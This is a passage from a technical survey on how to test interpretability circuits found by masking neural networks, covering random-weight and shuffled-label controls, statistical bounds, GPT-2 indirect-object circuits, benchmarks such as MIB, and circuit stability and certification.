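With high probability, the random network then contains, for every target of the given shape, a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's on all of these inputs. A mask over single weights is enough to select each subnetwork. The subnetwork could therefore generalise as well as the target to both held-out and shifted inputs, even though the full network computes nothing similar.

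The theorem proves only that the mask exists. Pensia and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Edge-popup evidently still finds good masks in practice. The proof also relies on removing single weights from a network whose weights are random and independent, so it doesn't apply to a search over the 144 attention heads of a trained BERT, where there are far fewer possible masks.

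*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to transformers. Its random transformer has four times as many layers as the target, and the mask turns half of them into layers that pass their input on almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. With high probability, masks for two targets that behave quite differently can leave exactly the same entries in any one weight matrix, because that matrix can belong to a pass-through layer in both subnetworks. Someone who examined only that matrix could not tell the two subnetworks apart.

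Wen and colleagues direct this argument at methods that examine one head or one matrix at a time, and say it doesn't contradict work on whole circuits. Their proof is about subnetworks that a mask could produce but training might never produce, so they also trained small transformers to close several types of brackets in the right order. All the models got at least 97 per cent right, but their attention patterns varied greatly with the random starting weights. On one sequence of brackets, the average difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the first layer could output only each bracket's type and depth.

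They also prove that a transformer can solve the bracket task while attending equally to every earlier position. Equal attention, like that in Drori's pronoun circuit, can therefore be a good mechanism, even though the full model didn't use it.

### A nonsense task in a trained language model

Drori tested a case between these extremes, a trained model given a new task. He changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the prompt "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is". *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of at least 95 per cent for the required word. The original pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The loss covered the whole vocabulary,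 so the circuit had to make "is" or "when" more likely than every other word, including the pronouns.

Drori finds it worrying that any circuit could perform a nonsense task. The full model has thousands of nodes, and 30 of them were enough to produce a behaviour the model had no reason to learn. If he had not known that the task was nonsense, the circuit's low loss and small size would have looked like evidence of a real mechanism.

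A more reassuring interpretation is that the search found a real gender detector and connected it to the wrong output. The model has to detect the gender of names to write "he" and "she" correctly, and it already uses "is" and "when" as ordinary words. On this interpretation, the circuit would be accurate about half of the mechanism, and the extra 20 nodes might be needed to make the unnatural connection. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed the larger circuit.

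Repeating the search with the names divided in ways that ignore gender could help to decide between these readings. There are 252 ways to divide the ten names in the prompts into an "is" group and a "when" group of five each. If the new circuits needed many more than 30 nodes, the original one was probably using a gender detector. If they also needed about 30, the search may simply have found enough nodes to tell ten names apart. Testing the original circuit on other names would help too.

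A commenter under the post objected to the broader worry. Searching through enough randomly shaped scraps of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, the commenter wrote, but we can still learn something about a screw's purpose from its shape. The commenter took Drori's concern to be the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained to match the full network. Drori replied that the subnetworks in the studies he had cited were never trained, and the commenter accepted the correction.

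The main objection still holds after this correction. Showing that a search can create a mechanism for a nonsense task doesn't prove that it also created the ones it finds for real tasks. But finding a working subnetwork is weaker evidence that the network learned that mechanism in training when the search had more masks to choose from. A researcher therefore needs to know how many masks were available and how well the search does when the network has no learned mechanism for the task.

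### Counting the masks

The number of masks also limits how misleading a good result on the fitting set can be. Suppose a researcher chooses one mask before seeing any data and tests it on N examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the chance of the mask's true error rate exceeding the measured one by more than g is at most e^(−2Ng²). If there are M possible masks, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting M · e^(−2Ng²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for g gives

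g = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

For masks that keep k of n parts, M is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such mask has a true error rate no more than g above its error on the fitting set. This includes whichever mask the search picks. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Possible masks | Number of masks | Examples | Largest gap, g |
|---|---|---|---|
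| One mask, fixed in advance | 1 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 10 of 48 heads | 6.5 billion | 100 | 0.36 |
| 10 of 48 heads | 6.5 billion | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 of a million weights | About 10^24,300 | 100 | 17 |

With 10 of 48 heads and 100 examples, a mask that makes 5 per cent errors on the fitting set could have a true error rate of up to 41 per cent. The limit is lower for a mask that makes no errors on the fitting set. A mask with true error rate e gets all 100 examples right with probability (1 − e)^100. Multiplying this by the number of possible masks, 6.5 billion, and setting the result to 0.05 gives e ≈ 0.23.

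For a mask that keeps 10,000 of a million weights, the bound g is above 1, which makes it uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. It would take about 28,000 examples to lower g to 1, which is still uninformative, and 2.8 million to lower it to 0.1.

The bound assumes that the fitting examples are independent draws from the same source as the held-out inputs, so it does not cover shifted inputs. A thousand of Drori's prompts could support a claim about more prompts with his ten names, but not about prompts with an eleventh name. The bound also requires the error on each example to lie between 0 and 1. Wrong answers and disagreements with the full model can be scored this way, but KL divergence has no upper limit.

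The researcher must also fix the set of possible masks without using the fitting examples. If they try several mask sizes, they must count the masks of every size tried, and refitting a bias afterwards adds choices that C(n, k) doesn't include. The frozen weights must not depend on the fitting examples either. If the full model was trained on those examples, it may have memorised them, and a mask could then have a low error on them that doesn't carry over to new examples.

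A vacuous bound doesn't show that a mask has overfitted. The FashionMNIST classifier that Christopherson and colleagues used has about 334,000 weights. For a mask that keeps 10 per cent of them and is fitted to 5,000 images, the bound g is about 3.3. But the edge-popup mask classified 77.7 per cent of the test images correctly, so its true gap can hardly be more than about 22 percentage points. The bound is loose because it treats every mask as a separate chance of being misled, even though many masks produce nearly the same predictions.

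Masks can overfit, though. Zhou and colleagues saw significant overfitting in two CIFAR-10 networks with more than two million weights each, and stopped those searches early. The simplest check is to test the finished mask on new examples. There is then only one mask to count, so 1,000 examples are enough to bring g down to about 0.04, provided the researcher doesn't use them to choose between masks.

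### Repeating the search with random weights

Held-out tests cannot show whether the full model had the mechanism, because masks on random networks pass them too. A more useful check is to run the same search on a network that has learned nothing. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this with BERT. They wanted to know what BERT learns about language before it is trained on a particular task, so they froze its weights and fitted hard-concrete masks over its neurons. They trained a classification layer on top at the same time. They then repeated the process on copies of BERT with random weights:

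| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Most of the 93.4 score on parts of speech doesn't depend on BERT's trained layers, since a mask on random layers scores only 5.9 points lower. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the word embeddings provide much of the information needed. For grammatical links the difference is 32.6 points, which is much better evidence that the trained layers contain something useful.

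The kept weights were also concentrated in particular layers of the trained model, with those for parts of speech lowest and those for names highest, but were spread evenly in the copy with random layers. This difference is further evidence that the mask found something the model learned in training.

Cao and colleagues compared masks with the usual method, which trains a small additional network on BERT's activations. For names, that network scored lower than the mask on the trained model (84.8) but much higher on the fully random one (53.3). It was better at learning the task by itself, which makes it a worse test of what BERT has already learned. They also tried masks that keep or remove each of 72 weight matrices as a whole. These still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. So few yes-or-no choices are unlikely to create much new ability, although the classification layer's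 weights were also trained and could contribute some.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapts this method to finding circuits. It omits the added classifier and can fit the mask to the full model's outputs using KL divergence. A control that does the same with a random network would be meaningless, because the network can match its own outputs perfectly by keeping every part. The control has to use the correct labels or the trained model's outputs as its target.

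A control can also fail because the search was badly tuned, so a fair control needs as much tuning as the real search. In the FashionMNIST experiments, edge-popup's accuracy on random weights ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 per cent, depending on the share of weights kept in each layer. The distribution of the random weights also matters. On ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 reached 68.0 per cent with normally distributed weights and 73.3 per cent when the weights in each layer differed only in sign.

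Even a fair control with random weights can't rule out that the search combined trained parts in a new way, so the trained control networks of Ahuja and colleagues are a useful addition.

### Shuffling labels and drawing masks at random

Shuffling the labels tests whether a search can create a behaviour from trained parts. The researcher keeps the trained weights but randomly shuffles the correct answers among the fitting examples. If the search still finds a mask of the same size with the same low loss, its success with the real labels was not evidence of a mechanism.

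There are about 6.5 billion ways to choose 10 of 48 heads. If the resulting masks' answers to 100 yes-or-no examples were independent random guesses, the best mask would match about 80 of the shuffled labels by luck, but would get only about half of any new examples right. Real masks share most of their computation, so their best score would probably be lower. Running the search on shuffled labels would show how much lower.

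Shuffling the label of each example separately mainly tests for memorisation. Testing whether the search can build a new rule requires consistent relabelling, as in Drori's task, where every female name leads to "when". Such a rule can also succeed on held-out prompts, so the main things to compare are the circuit's size and the loss it reaches. Cao and colleagues mention random control tasks as a check proposed for other methods, but they tested their own masks on random models.

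Comparing a learned mask with random masks of the same size, on the same weights and labels, tests whether the choice of parts matters. If the random masks do as well, the network has so many interchangeable parts that knowing which ones were kept explains little. In the FashionMNIST experiment, random masks scored 8.9 per cent and the mask learned by edge-popup scored 77.7 per cent with the same number of weights, so the choice was essential. But the weights themselves had random values, so beating random masks doesn't show that the full model had learned the task.

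How the researcher draws the random mask also matters. Suppose a learned mask keeps nine of ten heads in an early layer and one of ten in a late layer. A random mask with the same total would keep about five in each, and it might do badly only because it damages the early layer. A stricter control keeps as many heads in each layer as the learned mask does and randomises only which heads. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tried both kinds of random mask on three image networks. In two of them, random masks that matched the share kept in each layer were about as accurate as the chosen mask. The weights were retrained after masking, which gave the random masks a chance to recover that a frozen subnetwork would not have.

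## Testing circuits for one grammatical task in GPT-2

Controls with random weights or shuffled labels show how much a search can produce by itself. Researchers also need ways to judge a circuit that comes from a trained network and does its task well, and they have developed most of these on one task. In this task, GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. Drori's "him" or "her" task is a simplified version. Many teams have published circuits for this task in this model, so their tests are unusually easy to compare.

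### A circuit of 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first detailed circuit by hand. Working back from the output, they replaced the signal from one head at a time with its value from a sentence with different names, and looked for the heads whose replacement changed the answer most. They concluded that GPT-2 small does the task in three steps:

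1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Others carry this information to the last word, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group has two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to and so make the right answer less likely. Another has eight backup name movers, which take over if the regular name movers are missing. All the MLP layers stay in place.

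Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences that mention three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, because every original sentence repeats a name.

The measure of performance is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

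### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Their 26-head circuit has a value of 0.46. Its logit difference is 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

Later papers often rescale this. *MIB* uses

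f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated one. If the ablated model has no preference between the names, m(∅) = 0 and the 26 heads score 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. But suppose the replacement activations come from a sentence whose right answer is "John". The ablated model would then favour "John", perhaps by 3.56, and the same circuit would score (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56) = 0.94. A circuit with no preference at all would score 0.5. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ablated the rest.

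Averages can also hide errors on individual sentences. If the full model has logit differences of 3 and 3 on two sentences and the circuit has 7 and −1, both average 3, but the circuit gets the second sentence wrong. Yu and colleagues object to average logit differences partly because outliers can distort them.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same parts. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

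|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The backup heads show why this matters. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. A circuit without the backups could match the full model until it lost the same heads, and then fail completely.

Testing this fully would mean trying all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so the researchers tried only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But a search that built up K one head at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test.

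The minimality test checks whether the circuit needs every head. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone. Without removing K first, v may seem useless because other heads can substitute for it. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, against 0.46 for the fuller one, perhaps partly because it omits heads that work against the answer. But removing random sets or groups of heads quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the worse description.

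The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary sentences. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave 0.4 per cent, so the extra length wasn't the cause. But they tested only the full model on these sentences, so we don't know whether the 26 heads alone would make the same mistakes.

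### Statistical tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar ideas into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should outscore the full model about half the time (here, between 40 and 60 per cent).
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
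- Minimality: removing any connection (edge) from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming a variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
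| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits come from programs compiled directly into a transformer's weights, so their true mechanism is known. The two circuits that passed some of the tests come from very small transformers, and the two that failed all of them come from GPT-2 small.

The indirect-object circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model. But about 20 per cent of its edges could be removed without much effect.

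The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the full model scores higher, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low would fail, while one that is 5 too high on half the sentences and 5 too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, which is more likely with few examples. The paper didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

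### Zeros or activations from another sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that many published circuits look good only because researchers don't fully switch off the rest of the model. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks over weights and edges together and replaces everything outside the circuit with zero. They compared it with ACDC, an automatic search that tests edges one by one and replaces removed signals with activations from another sentence. When they replaced those signals with zeros instead, ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. DiscoGP's circuit scored 100 per cent with about 2 per cent of the edges and 2 per cent of the weights. When they removed that circuit, the remaining network scored 49.2 per cent.

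As evidence that substituted activations leak information, the paper reports how similar they are to the originals. On a scale where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction, the similarity is 0.996 for activations from a matched sentence, 0.943 for averaged activations, and 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence.

But high similarity doesn't show that the relevant information survived. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, yet if the second number indicates which name is repeated, the substitution has reversed the information the task depends on. ACDC's circuit may also have failed because zeros gave its components inputs unlike any they had received before, which Li and Janson call spoofing. And a mask trained with zeros can select a mechanism that works only when everything else is set to zero, as happened with some of Drori's circuits. The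 51.6 and 100 per cent therefore measure how well the two circuits work in isolation, not how closely they match what GPT-2 does.

The test sentences may also have helped. Yu and colleagues say they used templates in the order "When John and Mary…, John gave a drink to", where the answer is always the second name. A circuit that just copied the second name would score 100 per cent on these. Their printed example has the other order, so they may have used both, which would rule out this shortcut.

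### Fitting on 200 sentences and testing on 36,000

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, note that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples they had used to find them. The team, which includes all three researchers who described the BERT heuristic core, used separate examples to find and test circuits. For the indirect-object task, it fitted the mask on 200 sentences, validated on another 200 and tested on 36,084, all from a collection with 30 templates.

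Edge Pruning learns hard-concrete gates over edges. If an edge normally carries the activation y, and the same edge carries ỹ on a matched sentence with a different answer, the next component receives

z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ,

where z is the mask value. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, so the search rewards output faithfulness.

The table gives the KL divergence when the circuit keeps 3.4 per cent of the edges. EAP is a faster method that ranks edges by slope.

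| Method | 200 fitting sentences | 400 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

For comparison, the paper reports a divergence of 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. Fitting on 500 times as many sentences lowered Edge Pruning's divergence by only a fifth, so the small size of the fitting set explains little of the remaining mismatch. The test sentences use the same templates as the fitting sentences, so they test the circuits on held-out inputs but not on a shifted distribution.

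Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether a circuit's edges matter as much in the circuit as in the full model. They removed each edge first from the full model and then from the circuit, and compared the effects. Edges that mattered a lot in the full model also mattered a lot in the circuit, which is better evidence than matching outputs alone. A few edges mattered slightly in the circuit but not at all in the full model, perhaps because the circuit lacked backups for them. The test covers only edges that the mask kept, so it can't detect important edges that the mask removed.

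For a change in the kind of prompt, the best evidence in the paper comes from a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". One circuit was fitted to prompts with a plain instruction and the other to prompts with three worked examples. They kept 1,041 and 1,464 of about 3.9 million edges. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model:

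| Circuit fitted to | Instruction prompts | Prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompts | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Prompts with examples | 84.5% | 91.25% |

Changing the format lowered agreement by 11 points for one circuit and about 7 for the other. With only two possible answers, two unrelated guessers would agree about half the time, so these drops are considerable even though both circuits still work.

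*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used EAP to find circuits in GPT-2 with 5 per cent of the edges, and tested them on different sentence patterns. The circuit for ordinary two-person sentences scored only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. If these scores follow the f scale above, the circuit barely worked even on its original pattern, so its failure on new patterns is weak evidence of drift.

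### A benchmark with unseen names

*MIB* provides a common set of tasks, models and scores. Its 40,000 indirect-object sentences come in training, validation and public test sets, plus a private test set that researchers can use only by submitting their circuits. The private sentences contain names and objects that never appear in the public training or test sets. Testing on them can expose a circuit that works only for particular names, but not necessarily one that depends on the order of the names.

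Instead of judging a circuit at one size, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. Its two main scores are areas over the fraction kept, k:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR increases with task performance, while CMD measures distance from the full model. Suppose f is 0.6 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.4 over the other half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4 because it counts deviations above and below 1 equally as errors.

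Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Half the range covers circuits that keep more than half the edges, and only a tenth covers those that keep less than a tenth. A method could score well overall but do badly on circuits small enough for a person to read.

Learned masks and slope-based scores performed best at finding circuits on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in the competition based on this benchmark.

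### Two circuits in one small network

A high score doesn't mean that a circuit is the only one that could have achieved it. XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is enough to show this. Suppose a network has four hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − y)
- h₂ = ReLU(y − x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x + y)
- h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

It answers 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is above 0.5.

| x, y | Total with all four units | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
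|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of units gives the right answer on every possible input, so there are no new inputs on which to compare the pairs. Removing either unit from a pair breaks that pair. The first pair checks whether the inputs differ, while the second counts the ones and corrects the result when there are two. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for cases like this. The full network still works without h₁ and h₂, but removing them from the first circuit leaves nothing, so the first circuit is incomplete and a full explanation has to include both pairs.

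### Circuits that share 4 per cent of their edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. It found one circuit with DiscoGP, then ran the search again with an extra penalty for each edge in the first circuit. On the indirect-object task, both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in either. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

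The paper describes an overlap of this size as close to chance. But GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, roughly half of the 96 shared here.

With the first circuit removed, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46.2 per cent of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most other edges are off. In the XOR network, by contrast, removing one pair leaves the other working. The GPT-2 result suggests that such circuits aren't independent alternatives running side by side, although the paper concludes that they are all present and active in normal operation.

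Repeating the search 20 times on the indirect-object task gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Even so, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, so they look rather like a common core.

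How much the circuits overlap depends on the loss. When the researchers ran Edge Pruning with its usual KL loss, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34 per cent of their edges. With a loss based only on the task, this fell to 6.4 per cent. They suggest that the KL loss makes circuits look stable by preserving behaviour unrelated to the task. Matching more of the full model's output may also rule out more of the wrong circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues, who used the KL loss, found overlaps of 50 to 70 per cent across 12 random seeds.

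### Three edges through a head that opposes the answer

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* started from the 11 common edges and found a circuit with three edges that chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The signal goes from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had identified this same head as one of the two negative name movers. In the full model, it attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers that name's score. It is unclear how a circuit with no other heads can get the answer right so often.

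This is probably because the circuit keeps only the signal the head copies, and not the signals that determine where it attends. The head therefore attends equally to every word, as one of Drori's did, and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. If each occurrence lowers the score by one point, "John" loses two points and "Mary" loses one, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The head would then help the circuit produce the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

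Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" tests this explanation. Both names then occur twice, so the three-edge circuit should do no better than chance. The full model still prefers the right name about 77 per cent of the time.

The paper also tests whether the three edges are essential. DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit above 80 per cent accuracy without them when the data included both orders of names, but it could when the data had only one order. The paper concludes that the edges aren't essential. But when the order is fixed, a circuit only needs to copy the first name or the second, so these circuits may be doing an easier task.

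Removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Since the edges form a chain, removing one should disable it as completely as removing two, so something besides the chain must be involved.

The circuits are still useful because each shows that a certain set of parts is sufficient under a certain kind of ablation. Calling one of them the mechanism also requires evidence that the full model relies on those parts and uses them in the same way.

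### Changing the values in between

More test inputs can't always provide that evidence. Suppose one network multiplies whole numbers by long multiplication and another by repeated doubling. For 24 × 13, the first adds 72 and 240, while the second adds 24, 96 and 192. Both get 312, and they will agree on every other pair of whole numbers. So on any shifted input, a subnetwork using one method could reproduce the output of a full model using the other.

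The difference appears when a researcher changes an intermediate value. In the first network, the value for 24 times the last digit is 72. If the researcher replaces it with the corresponding value from 24 × 27, which is 168, and lets the calculation continue, long multiplication gives 240 + 168 = 408. The doubling network has no value for 24 times the last digit. The researcher could replace the terms for one or more doublings with the corresponding terms from 24 × 27, counting unused doublings as zero, but no such replacement gives 408.

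Wang and colleagues used this kind of experiment on the indirect-object circuit. The heads that detect the repeated name could steer later heads away from either the word "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. Either signal leads to "Mary" on an ordinary sentence, so the circuit's answers alone could not show which one the heads send. The researchers therefore replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as making the same change in the next group of heads. Changing only the names had less than 8 per cent of that effect, which indicates that the detecting heads mainly pass on a position.

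The second part of *MIB* scores methods by how well they locate such intermediate values. A proposed value counts as correct if replacing it in the explanation has the same effect as replacing the corresponding activations in the model. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains on such replacements to find where in the activations a value is stored. Because this search is also fitted to examples, it needs its own tests on held-out and shifted inputs. It also depends on someone first proposing the right intermediate value.

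## Circuits chosen to survive changes in the data

The circuit a search finds can depend on the examples the researcher collected. Someone who wrote another 100 sentences about Mary and John might have found a different circuit in the same model with the same method. If the search keeps the same parts when the examples change, the circuit's structure is stable. Stable structure, accuracy on shifted inputs and output faithfulness are separate properties, and a circuit can have any one without the other two.

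### Resampling the fitting set

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured both stability and agreement with the full model. They used EAP-IG, a variant of EAP that averages the slope over several points between the original input and an altered one. For each model and task, they made 100 new fitting sets by randomly sampling examples with replacement from the original set. They ran the whole search on each set and, in a separate test, on newly generated prompts.

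The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 80 in common, have an overlap of 0.67. The table gives the average overlap, followed by the share of inputs on which the circuits' answers differed from the full model's.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67, 11% | 0.88, 3% |
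| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39, 66% | 0.86, 15% |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42, 21% | 0.74, 24% |
| Singular or plural verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00, 8% | 1.00, 6% |
| Singular or plural verb, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66, 80% | 0.80, 77% |

The last row shows that a stable circuit can still be a poor match for the full model. On new prompts, the search kept returning much the same edges, but the circuits disagreed with the full model on 77 per cent of inputs.

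Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small fall short of this. Overlaps were higher on new prompts, probably because the two experiments differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. If the sets are the same size, resampling and using new prompts should make an average score vary by about the same amount, so the higher overlaps don't show that circuits tolerate new prompts better.

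Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When the researchers removed edges from GPT-2 small one at a time, without any approximation, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than their average. The search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can push an edge out of the circuit.

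The search settings also affect the resulting circuit. When the researchers changed how EAP-IG combined scores and what it substituted for removed signals in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the two resulting circuits for the later-year task had an overlap of only 0.086.

### Keeping only the parts that most runs agree on

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use this variation to decide which parts to keep. Their procedure can be added to any search that turns a set of examples into a mask:

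1. Delete each example from the fitting set with probability p. With 50 images and p = 0.6, about 20 remain.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which parts it keeps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Keep a part if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ. Otherwise the part is undecided, and the finished circuit leaves it out.

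Suppose we run the search for a crocodile circuit 1,000 times, and it keeps a channel that detects teeth 990 times, one that detects birds 600 times, and one that detects wheels 5 times. The method keeps the teeth channel and drops the wheel channel. It also drops the bird channel because the result is undecided, although an ordinary majority vote would have kept it. Because 1,000 runs only give an estimate of the true share of runs that keep a part, that estimate has to exceed the threshold by a small margin.

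The certificate is a guarantee about what happens if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in the fitting set. A changed example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. The chance that at least one of r changed examples survives is 1 − p^r, so a part's share of the votes can't change by more than that. A part that starts above τ still has a majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which means p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

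The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one change can lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55, and a second could take it below half, so the radius is 1.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit provably stays the same within this radius, but their proof shows only that the majority doesn't change. A part with 96 per cent of the votes could fall to 56 per cent after one replacement. It would still have a majority, but it would no longer pass the 95 per cent threshold, and a researcher who repeated the procedure would leave it out.

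### A unanimous vote for the wrong mask

The unit ReLU(a + b − c) from the first section shows why a certificate can't establish that a mask is right. If b equals c throughout the fitting set, b also equals c in every random sample from that set. A learned mask therefore keeps only a in every run, and the vote is unanimous.

Now suppose the researcher adds one example in which b and c differ. With p = 0.6, that example is missing from 60 per cent of the runs, and those runs still drop b and c. At best the two parts become undecided, so the finished circuit still leaves them out, even though the data now include the one example that could have exposed the mistake.

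The certificate concerns which parts the search selects, and its proof doesn't involve the circuit's outputs, so it also doesn't guarantee how the finished circuit behaves on new inputs. It doesn't establish that the parts do the same work as in the full model either, since a search can consistently choose the same one of several possible circuits.

The vote may also remove parts that the full model needs only occasionally. If a part matters on one image in ten, the search may keep it only when enough of those images remain after the deletion. Its share of the votes would then be too low for it to be kept, even though its effect on those images is real.

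### Crocodile circuits on unfamiliar photographs

In their main image experiments, Anani and colleagues looked for circuits for 100 ImageNet categories in ResNet-101, an image classifier. They used 50 images per category to score 3,840 channels by their relevance to that category, and set all channels outside the circuit to zero. They then tested the circuits on the same images and on four shifted sets.

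The table gives accuracy, with the share of channels kept in brackets. An ordinary circuit comes from a single run of the search. The last column is calculated from the accuracies. On ImageNet-A, for example, the full model is right on 7 per cent of the images and the certified circuits are right on 94 per cent, so they must give different answers on at least 87 per cent.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Highest possible agreement between certified circuits and full model |
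|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the fitting images | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) | 83% |
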